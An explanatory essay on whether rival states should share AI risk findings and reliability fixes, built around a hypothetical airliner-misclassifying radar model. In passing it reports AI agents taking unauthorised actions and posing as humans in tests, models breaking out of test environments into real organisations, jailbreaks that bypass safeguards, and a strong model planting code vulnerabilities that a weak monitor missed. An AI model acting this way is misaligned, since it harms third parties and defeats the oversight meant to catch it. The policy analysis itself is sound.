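# Withholding AI risk information and reliability techniques between rival states

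## What a state can know about AI dangers and keep to itself

Governments test the AI systems they use and learn how the systems fail and sometimes how to make them fail less often. If a rival state runs similar systems, the government has to decide whether to share what it learned. In a hypothetical case, State A's air force uses target-recognition models, software that reads radar returns and labels each aircraft as civilian or military. Its engineers discover that models trained in a common way mistake airliners for military aircraft under certain radar conditions, and after some months they find a fix. State B, a rival, very probably trains its models the same way. State A can tell State B, or it can stay silent and accept the risk that one of State B's air-defence batteries will fire on an airliner.

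Telling is not a single act, because State A knows four things and can release them separately:

1. that the flaw exists;
2. the conditions that trigger it, meaning the radar settings, angles or weather that produce the error;
3. the test that reveals it, a set of recorded radar returns with a procedure for running a model on them;
4. the fix, here a changed way of training the model.

In practice, State A can announce the flaw and withhold the fix, but it can hardly share the fix without revealing the flaw. An engineer in State B who received only the fix could train one model the old way and one the new way, then find the trigger conditions by looking for returns on which the models disagree. The test would reveal those conditions even faster, because its recorded returns are examples of them.

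Revealing only that the flaw exists gives away the least, because the general problem is common knowledge. A machine-learning model does worse when the inputs in use differ from its training examples, which engineers call distribution shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the simple example of a vision model that is trained on daytime images and then has to work at night. If x is the input and y the correct label, this is a covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the probability of a label given an input, p(y|x), stays the same. State A's flaw would be of this kind, with too few of the troublesome returns in the training set. (In a concept shift, the inputs look the same but the correct labels change, as they would if State B began to fly converted airliners as military tankers.) Models built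 specially for aerial imagery have the problem too. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) points to recent benchmarks in which such models may perform unevenly under different sorts of shift. State B's engineers therefore already suspect some weakness, and they would learn from State A that this one is real and worth looking for.

The trigger conditions are worth much more. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022) describes an experiment in which a neural network steered a simulated aircraft down a runway from camera images as day turned to night. The controller failed at 6:20 in the evening. It also failed consistently when the researchers simulated a camera knocked askew. Knowing that this controller fails at dusk tells an attacker when to strike, which is far more useful than knowing that vision-based controllers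 can fail under shift. If State B learned the radar conditions while State A's own batteries still ran the old models, it could time its flights to match them or try to produce them by jamming. State A's screens would then show airliners as military aircraft, and its crews would have to choose between firing on civilians and distrusting the screens, which would let real attackers through.

That danger shrinks as State A repairs its own batteries. After the repair, State A still has an advantage over State B, but it is an ugly one because State A would have to provoke State B into shooting at passengers to use it.

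State A's fix makes State B's weapon work better, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that in the conditions where the model performs poorly, State B's radar tracks 900 airliners and 100 military aircraft. The flawed model correctly labels 90 of the military aircraft but also labels 90 airliners as military. Half of its 180 alarms are false, so a sensible commander has a person check every one. With the fix, the model still catches 90 military aircraft but mislabels only 9 airliners, so about 91 per cent of its alarms are correct. The battery wastes fewer missiles, its crew can fire sooner, and State B may feel able to drop the human check. Whether the airliners end up safer depends on how State B acts on its greater confidence in the model.

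### Risk evidence, reliability and capability

Risk evidence consists of the test results, incident reports and known flaws that show how an AI system can cause harm. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or did something its operators had not authorised. A reliability technique is a method of testing, training, monitoring or design that makes an AI system more likely to do what its operators intend. State A's flaw and its trigger conditions are risk evidence, and the fix is a reliability technique. The test is both, because its results are evidence and its procedure is a technique that State B could run on every new model it builds.

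Capability is what a system can do, whether or not its operators want it to. In a chatbot, capability and reliability can be partly separated. A model may be able to write working attack code, and a reliability technique may stop it from doing so for strangers. In a weapon, the two are almost impossible to separate, because the operators intend the harm and want the weapon to destroy the right target more often. A technique that makes a weapon more reliable is therefore, almost by definition, one that makes it a better weapon.

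Even outside weapons, safety and capability are hard to separate. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) describes several ways this happens. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly, will instil whatever values the raters hold. An evaluation, a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it fails, may measure a model's skill at cyber attack and later help to train that skill. Research into the inner workings of models, whose main purpose is assurance, has in a few cases inspired designs that are more efficient but no safer. RAND adds that militaries would more readily use AI they could trust. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, use the term "capability externalities" for gains in performance that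 accompany gains in safety. They distinguish the worry that joint safety work will advance AI everywhere from the worry that it will help a rival catch up. State A already has its fix, so it mainly has to fear that a rival will catch up.

Some techniques help the weapon less than others. The monitor tested in the runway experiment raised an alert 68 minutes before the controller failed, while one of the methods it was compared with gave no alert until 65 minutes after the failure. Such a monitor tells the crew when to take over but does not improve the steering. If State A gave State B a monitor instead of the new training method, State B's batteries could hold fire in bad radar conditions but would be no more accurate in them. State B would still gain a militarily useful way of knowing when to trust its model, so sharing the monitor differs from sharing the training method only in degree.

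### How a state comes to hold such knowledge

A finding like State A's would most likely come from military testing. *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (2021), a guide for evaluators in the US Department of Defense, recommends choosing test data representative of real use, testing on data the model has not seen, disturbing the inputs, and then changing the conditions altogether. Representative data are hard for military evaluators to choose because they often cannot know what a contested battlefield will present. An air force with years of radar recordings from many regions can therefore find flaws that a newer one would miss, and a rival without the recordings would struggle to repeat the discovery. However, defence-funded research is not always secret. The Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the US Army both supported *Multiple Distribution Shift -- Aerial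 (MDS-A)* (2025), an openly published dataset for detecting errors in models under shifted conditions.

Governments have also set up civilian bodies to test the general-purpose models that companies build. The UK's AI Security Institute, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, studies what advanced AI can do and develops and tests ways to reduce the risks. The Indian Express reported in October 2026 that companies give the institute models before release under voluntary agreements (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). The institute's work produces direct evidence of risk. In August 2026, according to the newspaper, it disclosed that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had taken unauthorised actions during its cybersecurity tests. The agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. One agent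 created fake online identities and posed as a human while seeking a person's approval to run malicious code on a live website.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (2026), its main work is testing models for cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons risks. In May 2026 CAISI said that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what a model will do without them. The agreements allow testing in classified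 settings, and experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent leader. The Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

A radar classifier falls outside the centre's main subjects. A defence ministry would hold the evidence about one, and its staff keep information secret by habit.

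Companies also find flaws and report some of them. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its cybersecurity evaluation runs and disclosed three instances in which its models had reached the internet from test environments and broken into the systems of real organisations, according to The Indian Express. Every state can read such disclosures, but a government that has a testing agreement with a company may learn more, and learn it earlier.

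A state can also study its rival's systems directly. Anyone can download an open-weight model because its developer publishes the trained parameters. According to NIST, CAISI evaluated one from China, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026. The AI Security Institute tested the same model and found that it performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. But nobody publishes air-defence software, so to learn whether State B's batteries share the flaw, State A would need intelligence such as a captured radar unit, an intercepted test report or information from an engineer.

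The source of a state's knowledge limits what the state can do with it. A warning based on intelligence may expose the engineer who talked, and one based on a company's model may break a promise to that company. Developers who take part in the American testing scheme of June 2026 receive protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026). State A can most freely share what its own engineers found in its own models.

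### The forms of withholding

Withholding means keeping risk evidence or a reliability technique from another state, and it seldom requires lying. Classification is the most formal method because it is legally enforced. In Executive Order 14409, which created the June scheme, President Trump told agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. According to Mondaq, the director of the National Security Agency makes the final decision on which models cross the threshold. Officials can also leave a finding unpublished without classifying it. The same month, Hindustan Times reported in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, citing unnamed people, that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments but that its internal testing continued.

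State A might instead delay telling State B until all of its own batteries have the fix. Companies do something similar with products. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give its Mythos model to selected partners first so that they could strengthen their defences before a wider release, according to CBS News's *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). If State A sets no end date, its delay is hard to distinguish from a decision not to tell State B at all.

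A state can disclose a danger while withholding the details a rival could use. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) gives a civilian example. The institute had published detailed results on two named models, but it had also tested 22 models without naming them, in 1.8 million attempts to break their safeguards. Readers learned that every model's safeguards could be broken, but not which attacks worked on which model. State A could similarly announce that some radar classifiers misread airliners without saying under what conditions.

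A state can also restrict people and access. The American order provides for "trusted partners" who receive powerful models before others do. Academics who work with researchers in a rival state may have to check them against sanctions lists and consult export-control rules, as Bucknall and colleagues describe. Restrictions on contact hold back tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pass on by working together and can't fully write down. Even if State A published its new training method in full, State B's engineers might fail to make it work without spending a few weeks with the people who invented it.

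State B cannot easily tell most of these cases apart. If it hears nothing, State A may be withholding a finding, may be waiting to release it, or may never have made it.

### Rivals, allies and the public

A state may keep a finding from a rival, an ally or its own public, but these choices constrain one another. State B can read whatever State A publishes, so State A cannot keep the trigger conditions from State B while publishing them for its own citizens. It could, however, tell State B through a private channel without telling its citizens. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister had the AI Security Institute's letter to him on the growing risks of AI published, as 10 Downing Street announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, and every foreign government could read it the same afternoon.

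Allies fall in between. They can receive a finding under a secrecy agreement, though this increases the number of people who might leak it, and an alliance does not guarantee that they will receive it. In September 2026, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* covered reports that the British institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. The White House had asked for the delay until it finished its own review, according to reports later summarised by The Indian Express, and the institute said that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. By October, a British minister said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, though he did not list them all. The United States had no quarrel with Britain over AI safety, but an ally can end up as uninformed as a rival merely because it is given access later.

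In State A's case, the passengers and crews of other countries' airlines that fly near State B's batteries have the most to lose, and they belong to none of these groups. To keep its aircraft out of danger, an airline would need only the trigger conditions or a list of routes and hours to avoid. But State B can see the flights change course on its own radar and ask why, so warning the airlines would partly warn State B too.

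## What governments now publish and hold back

State A gains nothing by hiding a flaw that State B's engineers already know about. Before State A's officials debate the harm that disclosure could do, they should find out what State B can already read. State B can read a good deal about commercial AI models, because several governments test them and publish some of the results, but almost nothing about military systems. In both fields, governments are far more willing to announce that a weakness exists than to explain how to trigger it.

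### British and American test results

The UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed, set its publication policy in its first months. Its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) committed it to publishing "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on anything proprietary, sensitive or related to national security. The institute keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of its tests, since a developer that had the questions could train a model on the answers and make the score meaningless.

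The AI Safety Institute published its early findings but did not publish the questions and prompts behind them. It put 101 microbiology questions to a series of models and reported that accuracy rose from about 5 per cent in 2021 to 60 per cent in 2023. It also reported that users got past one model's safeguards immediately with basic prompts, and that more sophisticated attacks took a couple of hours. In May 2024 it released partial results on five leading models under the names red, purple, green, blue and yellow, according to Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024).

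The institute shares its tools and reliability research more freely. It has released its software for evaluating language models, which anyone can use to build their own tests. Its 2024 document also described an experiment by Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory, on using a weak AI model to supervise a stronger one. The strong model wrote code with deliberate vulnerabilities, and the weak model missed about half of them. Because Britain published this finding, any state that plans to rely on such a monitor can use it.

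The UK's AI Security Institute shares more with some recipients than with the public. The government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists AI companies, national security partners and "international counterparts" among those who receive the institute's findings as part of its daily work. The public gets summaries, such as the institute's first trends report of December 2025, which drew on two years of evaluations. A rival government would normally get only the summaries.

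In the United States, CAISI has published its evaluations of some Chinese models. It has also published *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, which gives lessons from a contest in which outsiders attacked AI agents to find their weaknesses. But CAISI also works for the security agencies. When it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it said one purpose was to give the government a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition". The taskforce that joins in its tests includes experts from the Defense Department and the National Security Agency, and by May it had members from more than ten agencies, according to NIST. CAISI's evaluators therefore have good reason to withhold some results.

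The rules for the newer American reviews are secret. Under the June 2026 executive order, companies can voluntarily give the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The White House finished the framework for these reviews by the beginning of August and told the companies about it at a closed meeting, but had not published it as of September. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or even say who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model. The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for the framework and received 132 pages of records. Gary Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, judged that these revealed the framework "very partly". State B would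 thus have trouble learning what American reviewers look for, let alone their results.

Governments withhold some findings for reasons that have little to do with security. In autumn 2024, researchers took part in a red-teaming exercise linked to NIST at a computer-security conference and wrote a report on the weaknesses they found. The government never released it. Wired reported this in August 2025, and a participant confirmed it in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025). The participant noted that the report was due in January 2025, as the administration changed, and left readers to draw their own conclusions.

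Nobody has established why the report was withheld. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, one anonymous participant suspected political resistance to work on diversity. A former NIST employee recalled that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden too, and the Commerce Department and NIST declined to comment. The new administration's AI plan called for this kind of exercise in July 2025. NIST did publish a report on a different pilot from the same programme. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of seven applications from five organisations in three harmless scenarios, including a meal planner and a task about television spoilers. A rival state that assumed the missing report contained military secrets would probably have been wrong.

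### Classification, export control and the order of June 2026

American officials can keep a finding from foreigners by classifying it or by controlling its export. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, lets them classify information about the vulnerabilities of systems related to national security if its release could be expected to do damage. The order also bars them from classifying basic scientific research that has no clear connection to national security. Under rules like these, State A could classify its trigger conditions but not the general observation that models do worse on unfamiliar inputs.

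Export controls also cover unclassified information. Under Commerce Department regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. The regulations exclude published information and most university research intended for publication. As a result, an American engineer can often publish a new method online but may need a licence to explain the unpublished version to a Chinese colleague.

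Weapons fall under stricter State Department rules, which define technical data to include information needed to operate, test or modify a weapon. A similar definition would cover State A's trigger conditions, test and fix. State A's engineers could not quietly warn State B's engineers at a conference, and even the government would need its own lawyers' approval to share the fix.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to a commercial AI model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. According to NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026), Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, available only to a small group of approved organisations. On 12 June the department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Mondaq's *AI Company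 Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called it the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone rather than try to sort its users by nationality.

The order rested on evidence of risk. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that a trusted partner of the government, which CNN identified as Amazon, claimed to have found a jailbreak that would bypass Fable's safeguards and give a user the abilities of Mythos. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) instead credits officials with finding the bypass. Anthropic disputed its importance, calling the jailbreaks simple and saying that other public models had similar weaknesses. According to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI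 models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, the company also complained that the government had given it only "verbal evidence of a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". If so, the government withheld details even from the company that had to repair the flaw.

The order denied foreign testers the most direct way to settle that dispute. They could not try the bypass on Fable 5, measure how much dangerous ability it released, or run the same attack on Fable and on models from their own countries to see whether the weakness was general. As written, the order applied to the staff of Britain's AI Security Institute as well as to any Chinese laboratory. It also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the model, so some of the people best placed to fix the safeguard could not work on it. Foreign testers could still study older models such as Claude Opus 4.8.

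In late June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, which gave them several days' use of the model before foreign defenders had it back. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, eighteen days after the ban began. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic had "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks", according to a Financial Times report repeated in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). By August the British institute was publishing its own findings about Mythos 5's behaviour, so the order delayed foreign knowledge of the model but did not prevent it.

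Britain's AI testing institute went without access to Mythos 5.1 in September, even though no export order required this. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the institute had never before missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model. British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies, although the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release just a week earlier. A foreign tester's access now varies by company and from month to month, and the written rules do not reliably predict it.

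### China and the shared bodies

China publishes on the same dangers, mostly through standards committees and state-backed laboratories. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of Chinese and foreign models for skills such as cyber attack, deception and self-replication. It reported that no model had crossed its red lines, but that most had reached its yellow zone, a warning level, for persuasion and manipulation. In September 2025, China's national cybersecurity standards committee issued a second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers the loss of human control over AI and the misuse of AI to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. British and American testers study the same subjects, and it would be hard to argue that Chinese researchers have not thought of them.

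Chinese companies also disclose a great deal by releasing open-weight models, which foreign governments can test themselves, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Governments may have to run their own tests because open models often come without the safety testing that closed ones receive, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN 79 OpenAI agents covert cooperation*.

Rival governments support one common review of the evidence on the risks of advanced AI, the International AI Safety Report. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it and the UK AI Security Institute coordinates it. About 30 countries and international organisations backed the 2026 edition, including Britain, China and the European Union. The United States backed the first edition but declined to back this one. The report draws on published research, so governments can support it without revealing secrets, and both American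 and Chinese engineers can read it.

Testing bodies cooperate within a narrower group. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States founded a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, without China. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, reflecting its interest in how to test models well. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published a note on what the members agreed on about evaluation and what they had yet to settle. Chinese testers can read such notes but don't take part in the discussions behind them, where members share most of their tacit knowledge. Washington and Beijing agreed on a separate incident channel for emergencies in September 2026.

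### Weapons reviews and military declarations

None of these bodies would have told State B about a flaw in a radar classifier. The military equivalents of a published evaluation are the legal review and the test report, and states seldom release either. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires its parties to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. Reviewers of an air-defence system would need to know how often it mistakes civilian aircraft for military ones, so a careful review by State A should contain much of its risk evidence. But the article does not require a state to share its review. States release test data even less often, because the data can reveal trigger conditions.

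The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, though not China or Russia. Endorsing states agree to conduct legal reviews, test systems rigorously throughout their lives for well-defined uses, and build in safeguards, such as a way to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding, and states can carry out all of these measures without publishing any results.

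The other set came from the February 2026 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain in A Coruña, Spain. Its outcome document, REAIM (2026), goes somewhat further on exchange between states. The section on national measures covers legal reviews, robust testing, audit trails and incident reporting. A separate section on international measures invites states to share information on their policies, oversight, and methods for legal reviews and risk assessments, "where consistent with national security". It also suggests facility visits, exchanges of lessons learned, and arrangements for communicating in a crisis.

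Under this document, states would exchange their methods of review but keep reports of actual incidents in their own records. State A could tell State B that it tests its classifiers on unfamiliar radar returns, receive a description of State B's procedure in reply, and comply fully without mentioning airliners. The exchange would still have some value, because if State B's engineers had never run such tests, they might start and find the flaw themselves.

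But the states most likely to need the exchange did not sign. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit endorsed the document on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs later published a list of 45 names, which includes Britain, France, Japan, Pakistan and Ukraine, but not the United States, China, Russia, India or Israel. According to the Singapore research school RSIS (2026), more than 50 countries had endorsed the first summit's document in 2023 and more than 60 the second's in 2024, and this was the first document that neither the United States nor China supported.

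The low count is weak evidence that states object to sharing test methods. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some governments hesitate over any joint agreement (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*). Whatever the reason, State A could not count on a rival's signature to learn what the rival tests.

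### How long a secret lasts

If State A's finding is not public, its officials still have to guess how soon State B will make the same discovery. The nearest thing to a measurement is the lag between the best closed commercial AI models and the best open-weight ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put this lag at about four months in May 2026. For cyber skills alone, the British institute put it at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months in 2025, according to the Center for AI Safety. On these figures, developers who cannot see inside the leading closed models match them in about half a year, and the lag is shrinking.

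A simple calculation shows how much depends on whether safety findings spread as quickly. Suppose that State A needs nine months to repair all its batteries and wants to keep the secret until it has finished. Suppose also that State B has not found the flaw yet and has the same chance of finding it in any month. If State B would take m months on average, the probability that the secret survives for t months is

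P(t) = e^(−t/m).

If m, the average time State B would need, is 5.5 months, the middle of the British range, the secret has about a 19 per cent chance of lasting the nine months. If m is two years, the chance is about 69 per cent. State A's plan looks reckless in the first case and fairly sensible in the second, but nobody has measured m for a flaw of this kind.

A safety method could take longer to rediscover than a capability takes to copy. Developers know which capabilities to pursue because the leading companies advertise them and publish scores, but State B's engineers might never look for a hidden flaw that nobody has publicized. Developers of open models can also study closed models' answers and train their own models on those answers, whereas State B cannot query State A's air-defence software. Developers of open and closed models work with much the same internet text, but State A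 found its flaw in radar recordings that State B may not have.

Rediscovery could also come much sooner. A developer needs vast computing power to match a frontier model, but an engineer with the right recordings might need only a few weeks to show that a classifier confuses airliners with bombers. State B may have found this flaw last year and kept it secret. A near miss with an airliner could reveal it at once. The published lags compare only the models that developers have released, and a state's laboratories may hold better ones. AI systems that help with research could shorten the search for flaws as well as for capabilities.

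State A would do better to estimate separately how long each thing it knows will stay secret. The existence of some flaw under unusual conditions is hardly a secret even now. The trigger conditions could stay hidden for years if State B lacks suitable radar recordings, or for weeks if it has them and someone thinks to look. The fix would probably not stay secret much longer than the trigger conditions, because engineers who know which radar returns confuse a model usually start by adding more of those returns to its training data. State A's intelligence officers could look for signs that State B is collecting radar data on airliners in odd weather, or has suddenly begun to retrain its classifiers. Either would suggest that the secret is already nearly worthless.

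## Why a state would refuse to share

If State A's officials judge that State B has not found the flaw and will not find it soon, they might give six main reasons for keeping what they know secret. Few of these reasons apply to all four things that State A knows: that the flaw exists, what triggers it, how to test for it and how to fix it. For example, an official may have a sound reason to hide the fix but no reason to hide the flaw's existence.

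### The method would make the rival stronger

The most obvious objection to sharing is that State A would be improving an enemy's air defences. How far this objection applies to AI in general depends on whether engineers can make a system safer without also making it more capable.

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, argues that a state can publish its alignment methods without losing any strategic advantage. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. The essay imagines that the United States has found a better way to detect deceptive outputs. If it classifies the method, its adversaries carry on with less safe systems, and the risk that somebody loses control of one stays the same. Publishing the method would make everyone's systems safer, and the United States would keep its lead because, according to the essay,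 alignment methods don't help anyone train a bigger model.

The essay acknowledges that one well-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, also adds capability. It made chatbots less harmful, but it also made them better at following instructions, which is much of what customers pay for. The essay therefore ranks methods by how much capability they add. Monitoring systems, evaluation benchmarks and tools for inspecting a model's inner workings add little. For mixed methods, a state could remove the details that matter most for capability before sharing, or accept a small loss where it can't.

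Test scores are a poor guide to where a method belongs on that spectrum. The 2024 study *Safetywashing* compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their scores on tests of general ability. More capable models did better on many of the safety benchmarks, so a developer could report progress on safety just by training a stronger model.

More recent work asks whether a safety method can make an otherwise unusable system usable. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that alignment difficulties may themselves hold back capability, since nobody can make good use of an uncontrollable system. More than 100 people, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei, contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which supports arguments both for and against sharing. It says that certain safety advances offer "minimal competitive edge" and compares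 them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. But it also calls worries about reliability and security "leading bottlenecks to adoption" of AI agents, and a state that removed such a bottleneck for its rival would be giving up an advantage.

Even methods that seem to add safety and little else can help an enemy. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes one such method, which adds synthetic text to a model's training data to give it better tendencies from the start, with only a marginal effect on its general capabilities. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because they give whoever runs a system fine control over it. Such techniques may make a hostile government more dangerous by making its AI systems obey it more reliably.

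The risk of sharing a reliability technique depends on what holds the rival back. The technique will not supply computing power that State B lacks, but it would give State B the reliability it needs if it has a capable system that its commanders don't trust. State B already has its radars and missiles, and the fix would remove most of the false alarms that make a commander check every target. The essay's argument therefore fails for State A's fix, though it works well for disclosing that the flaw exists, because State B would learn only that its weapon is worse than it thought.

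The test is a harder case, because developers can train towards whatever an evaluation measures. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the techniques evaluators use to get the best performance out of a model can also become features. Telling language models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their reasoning models.

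### Disclosure exposes the state that makes it

Sharing would also reveal State A's own weaknesses and capabilities. The trigger conditions would show State B where to attack any battery that State A had not yet repaired. The radar returns recorded in the test would show what State A's radars can see, and perhaps where they are. Even announcing the flaw without details would show that State A tests its models well enough to find it.

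The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman found the same problem in arms control. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), they argued that treaties are rare because monitoring has to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying but not so much that it threatens the state's security. Later work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe suggests that this is harder when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, because inspectors have to see more, and when the technology is deeply integrated into a state's armed forces and economy, because whatever inspectors see gives more away. AI has both features, and *The Manhattan Trap* concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. State A faces a similar difficulty even though it is not negotiating a treaty, because State B may not believe the flaw is real without the details that State A most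 wants to hide.

Working with a rival would expose more than sending it a document would. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the United States and its allies develop advanced AI in a public-private partnership. It rejects letting adversaries join because the risk of espionage and theft would be unacceptably high. Yet it suggests that the partnership could share information with those adversaries, as states do under arms control agreements, and might host inspections. The risk of espionage is therefore a strong reason to keep State B's engineers out of the laboratory, but a much weaker reason to withhold all information from them.

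Hiding capabilities can also make a race more dangerous. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager modelled states that trade safety against performance while racing to use a military technology that could cause a disaster for all of them. States that can see one another's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that open information is less risky on the whole, except in races where a small lead very probably decides the winner. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), reached a similar result with a model of two firms choosing how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. In that model, hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

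Both models concern how capable each side is, not where an enemy could best attack it. They give State A some reason to let State B know how good its testing is, but no reason to publish the trigger conditions while those conditions still make its own batteries fail.

### The flaw could be useful in a war

State A's air force may want to keep the flaw secret so that it can try to confuse State B's batteries by jamming in a war. Intelligence agencies have long reasoned this way about flaws in software.

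Withholding information to keep a rival from fixing a flaw requires more complete secrecy than withholding it for any other reason. If State A announced that radar classifiers sometimes mistake airliners for military aircraft, State B's engineers would look for the problem. State A would therefore have to hide the flaw's existence, as well as the conditions that trigger it, the test that reveals it and the fix.

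But the air force would be relying on State B not to find the flaw before the war, which is becoming less likely. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, new AI models have increased the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000 per cent. Engineers can also use AI to look for weaknesses in a classifier, although these are not software bugs. State A could also probably surprise State B with the flaw only once, because the attack would give State B many recordings of its model failing.

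The argument for keeping a flaw secret for use in war is stronger when the flaw endangers only soldiers. If State B's model mistook inflatable decoys for tanks, State A's silence would do civilians little harm. In the airliner case, passengers fly past State B's batteries every day while State A waits for a war that may never happen.

### A safer weapon may be used less carefully

State A's officials could also withhold the fix because they are concerned for those passengers. People sometimes take more risks when a safety measure makes each use safer, which economists call risk compensation. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. If State B had the fix, it might drop its human check, move its batteries closer to air routes or keep them on higher alert.

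*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that a more reliable component does not necessarily make a system safer. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes developers as willing to give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. A better safety technique lets them increase either safety or usefulness, and an air force may well choose a more useful weapon.

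In *Notes on risk compensation*, Trammell (2024) expects this behaviour to more than cancel the benefit of a safety measure if doing without the system is better than suffering the disaster, and if fear of the disaster makes people use the system far less than they would like. He notes that if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, almost nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Later safety work did make flying safer, because an airline gains little by flying recklessly. Racing drivers, by contrast, can win by going slightly faster, and studies of NASCAR have found especially strong evidence of risk compensation.

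Military rivals, like racing drivers and unlike airlines, tend to use safety improvements to take more risks. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a model in which every developer learns how to make its systems safer, then uses the improvement to try to outcompete the others with riskier, more capable systems, which cancels the whole benefit. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports a similar result from a model of races between states, where investment in safety can raise the risk by encouraging states to deploy less mature systems sooner. Experiments also suggest that competition makes people less careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which participants often took greater risks when doing so improved their position relative to others.

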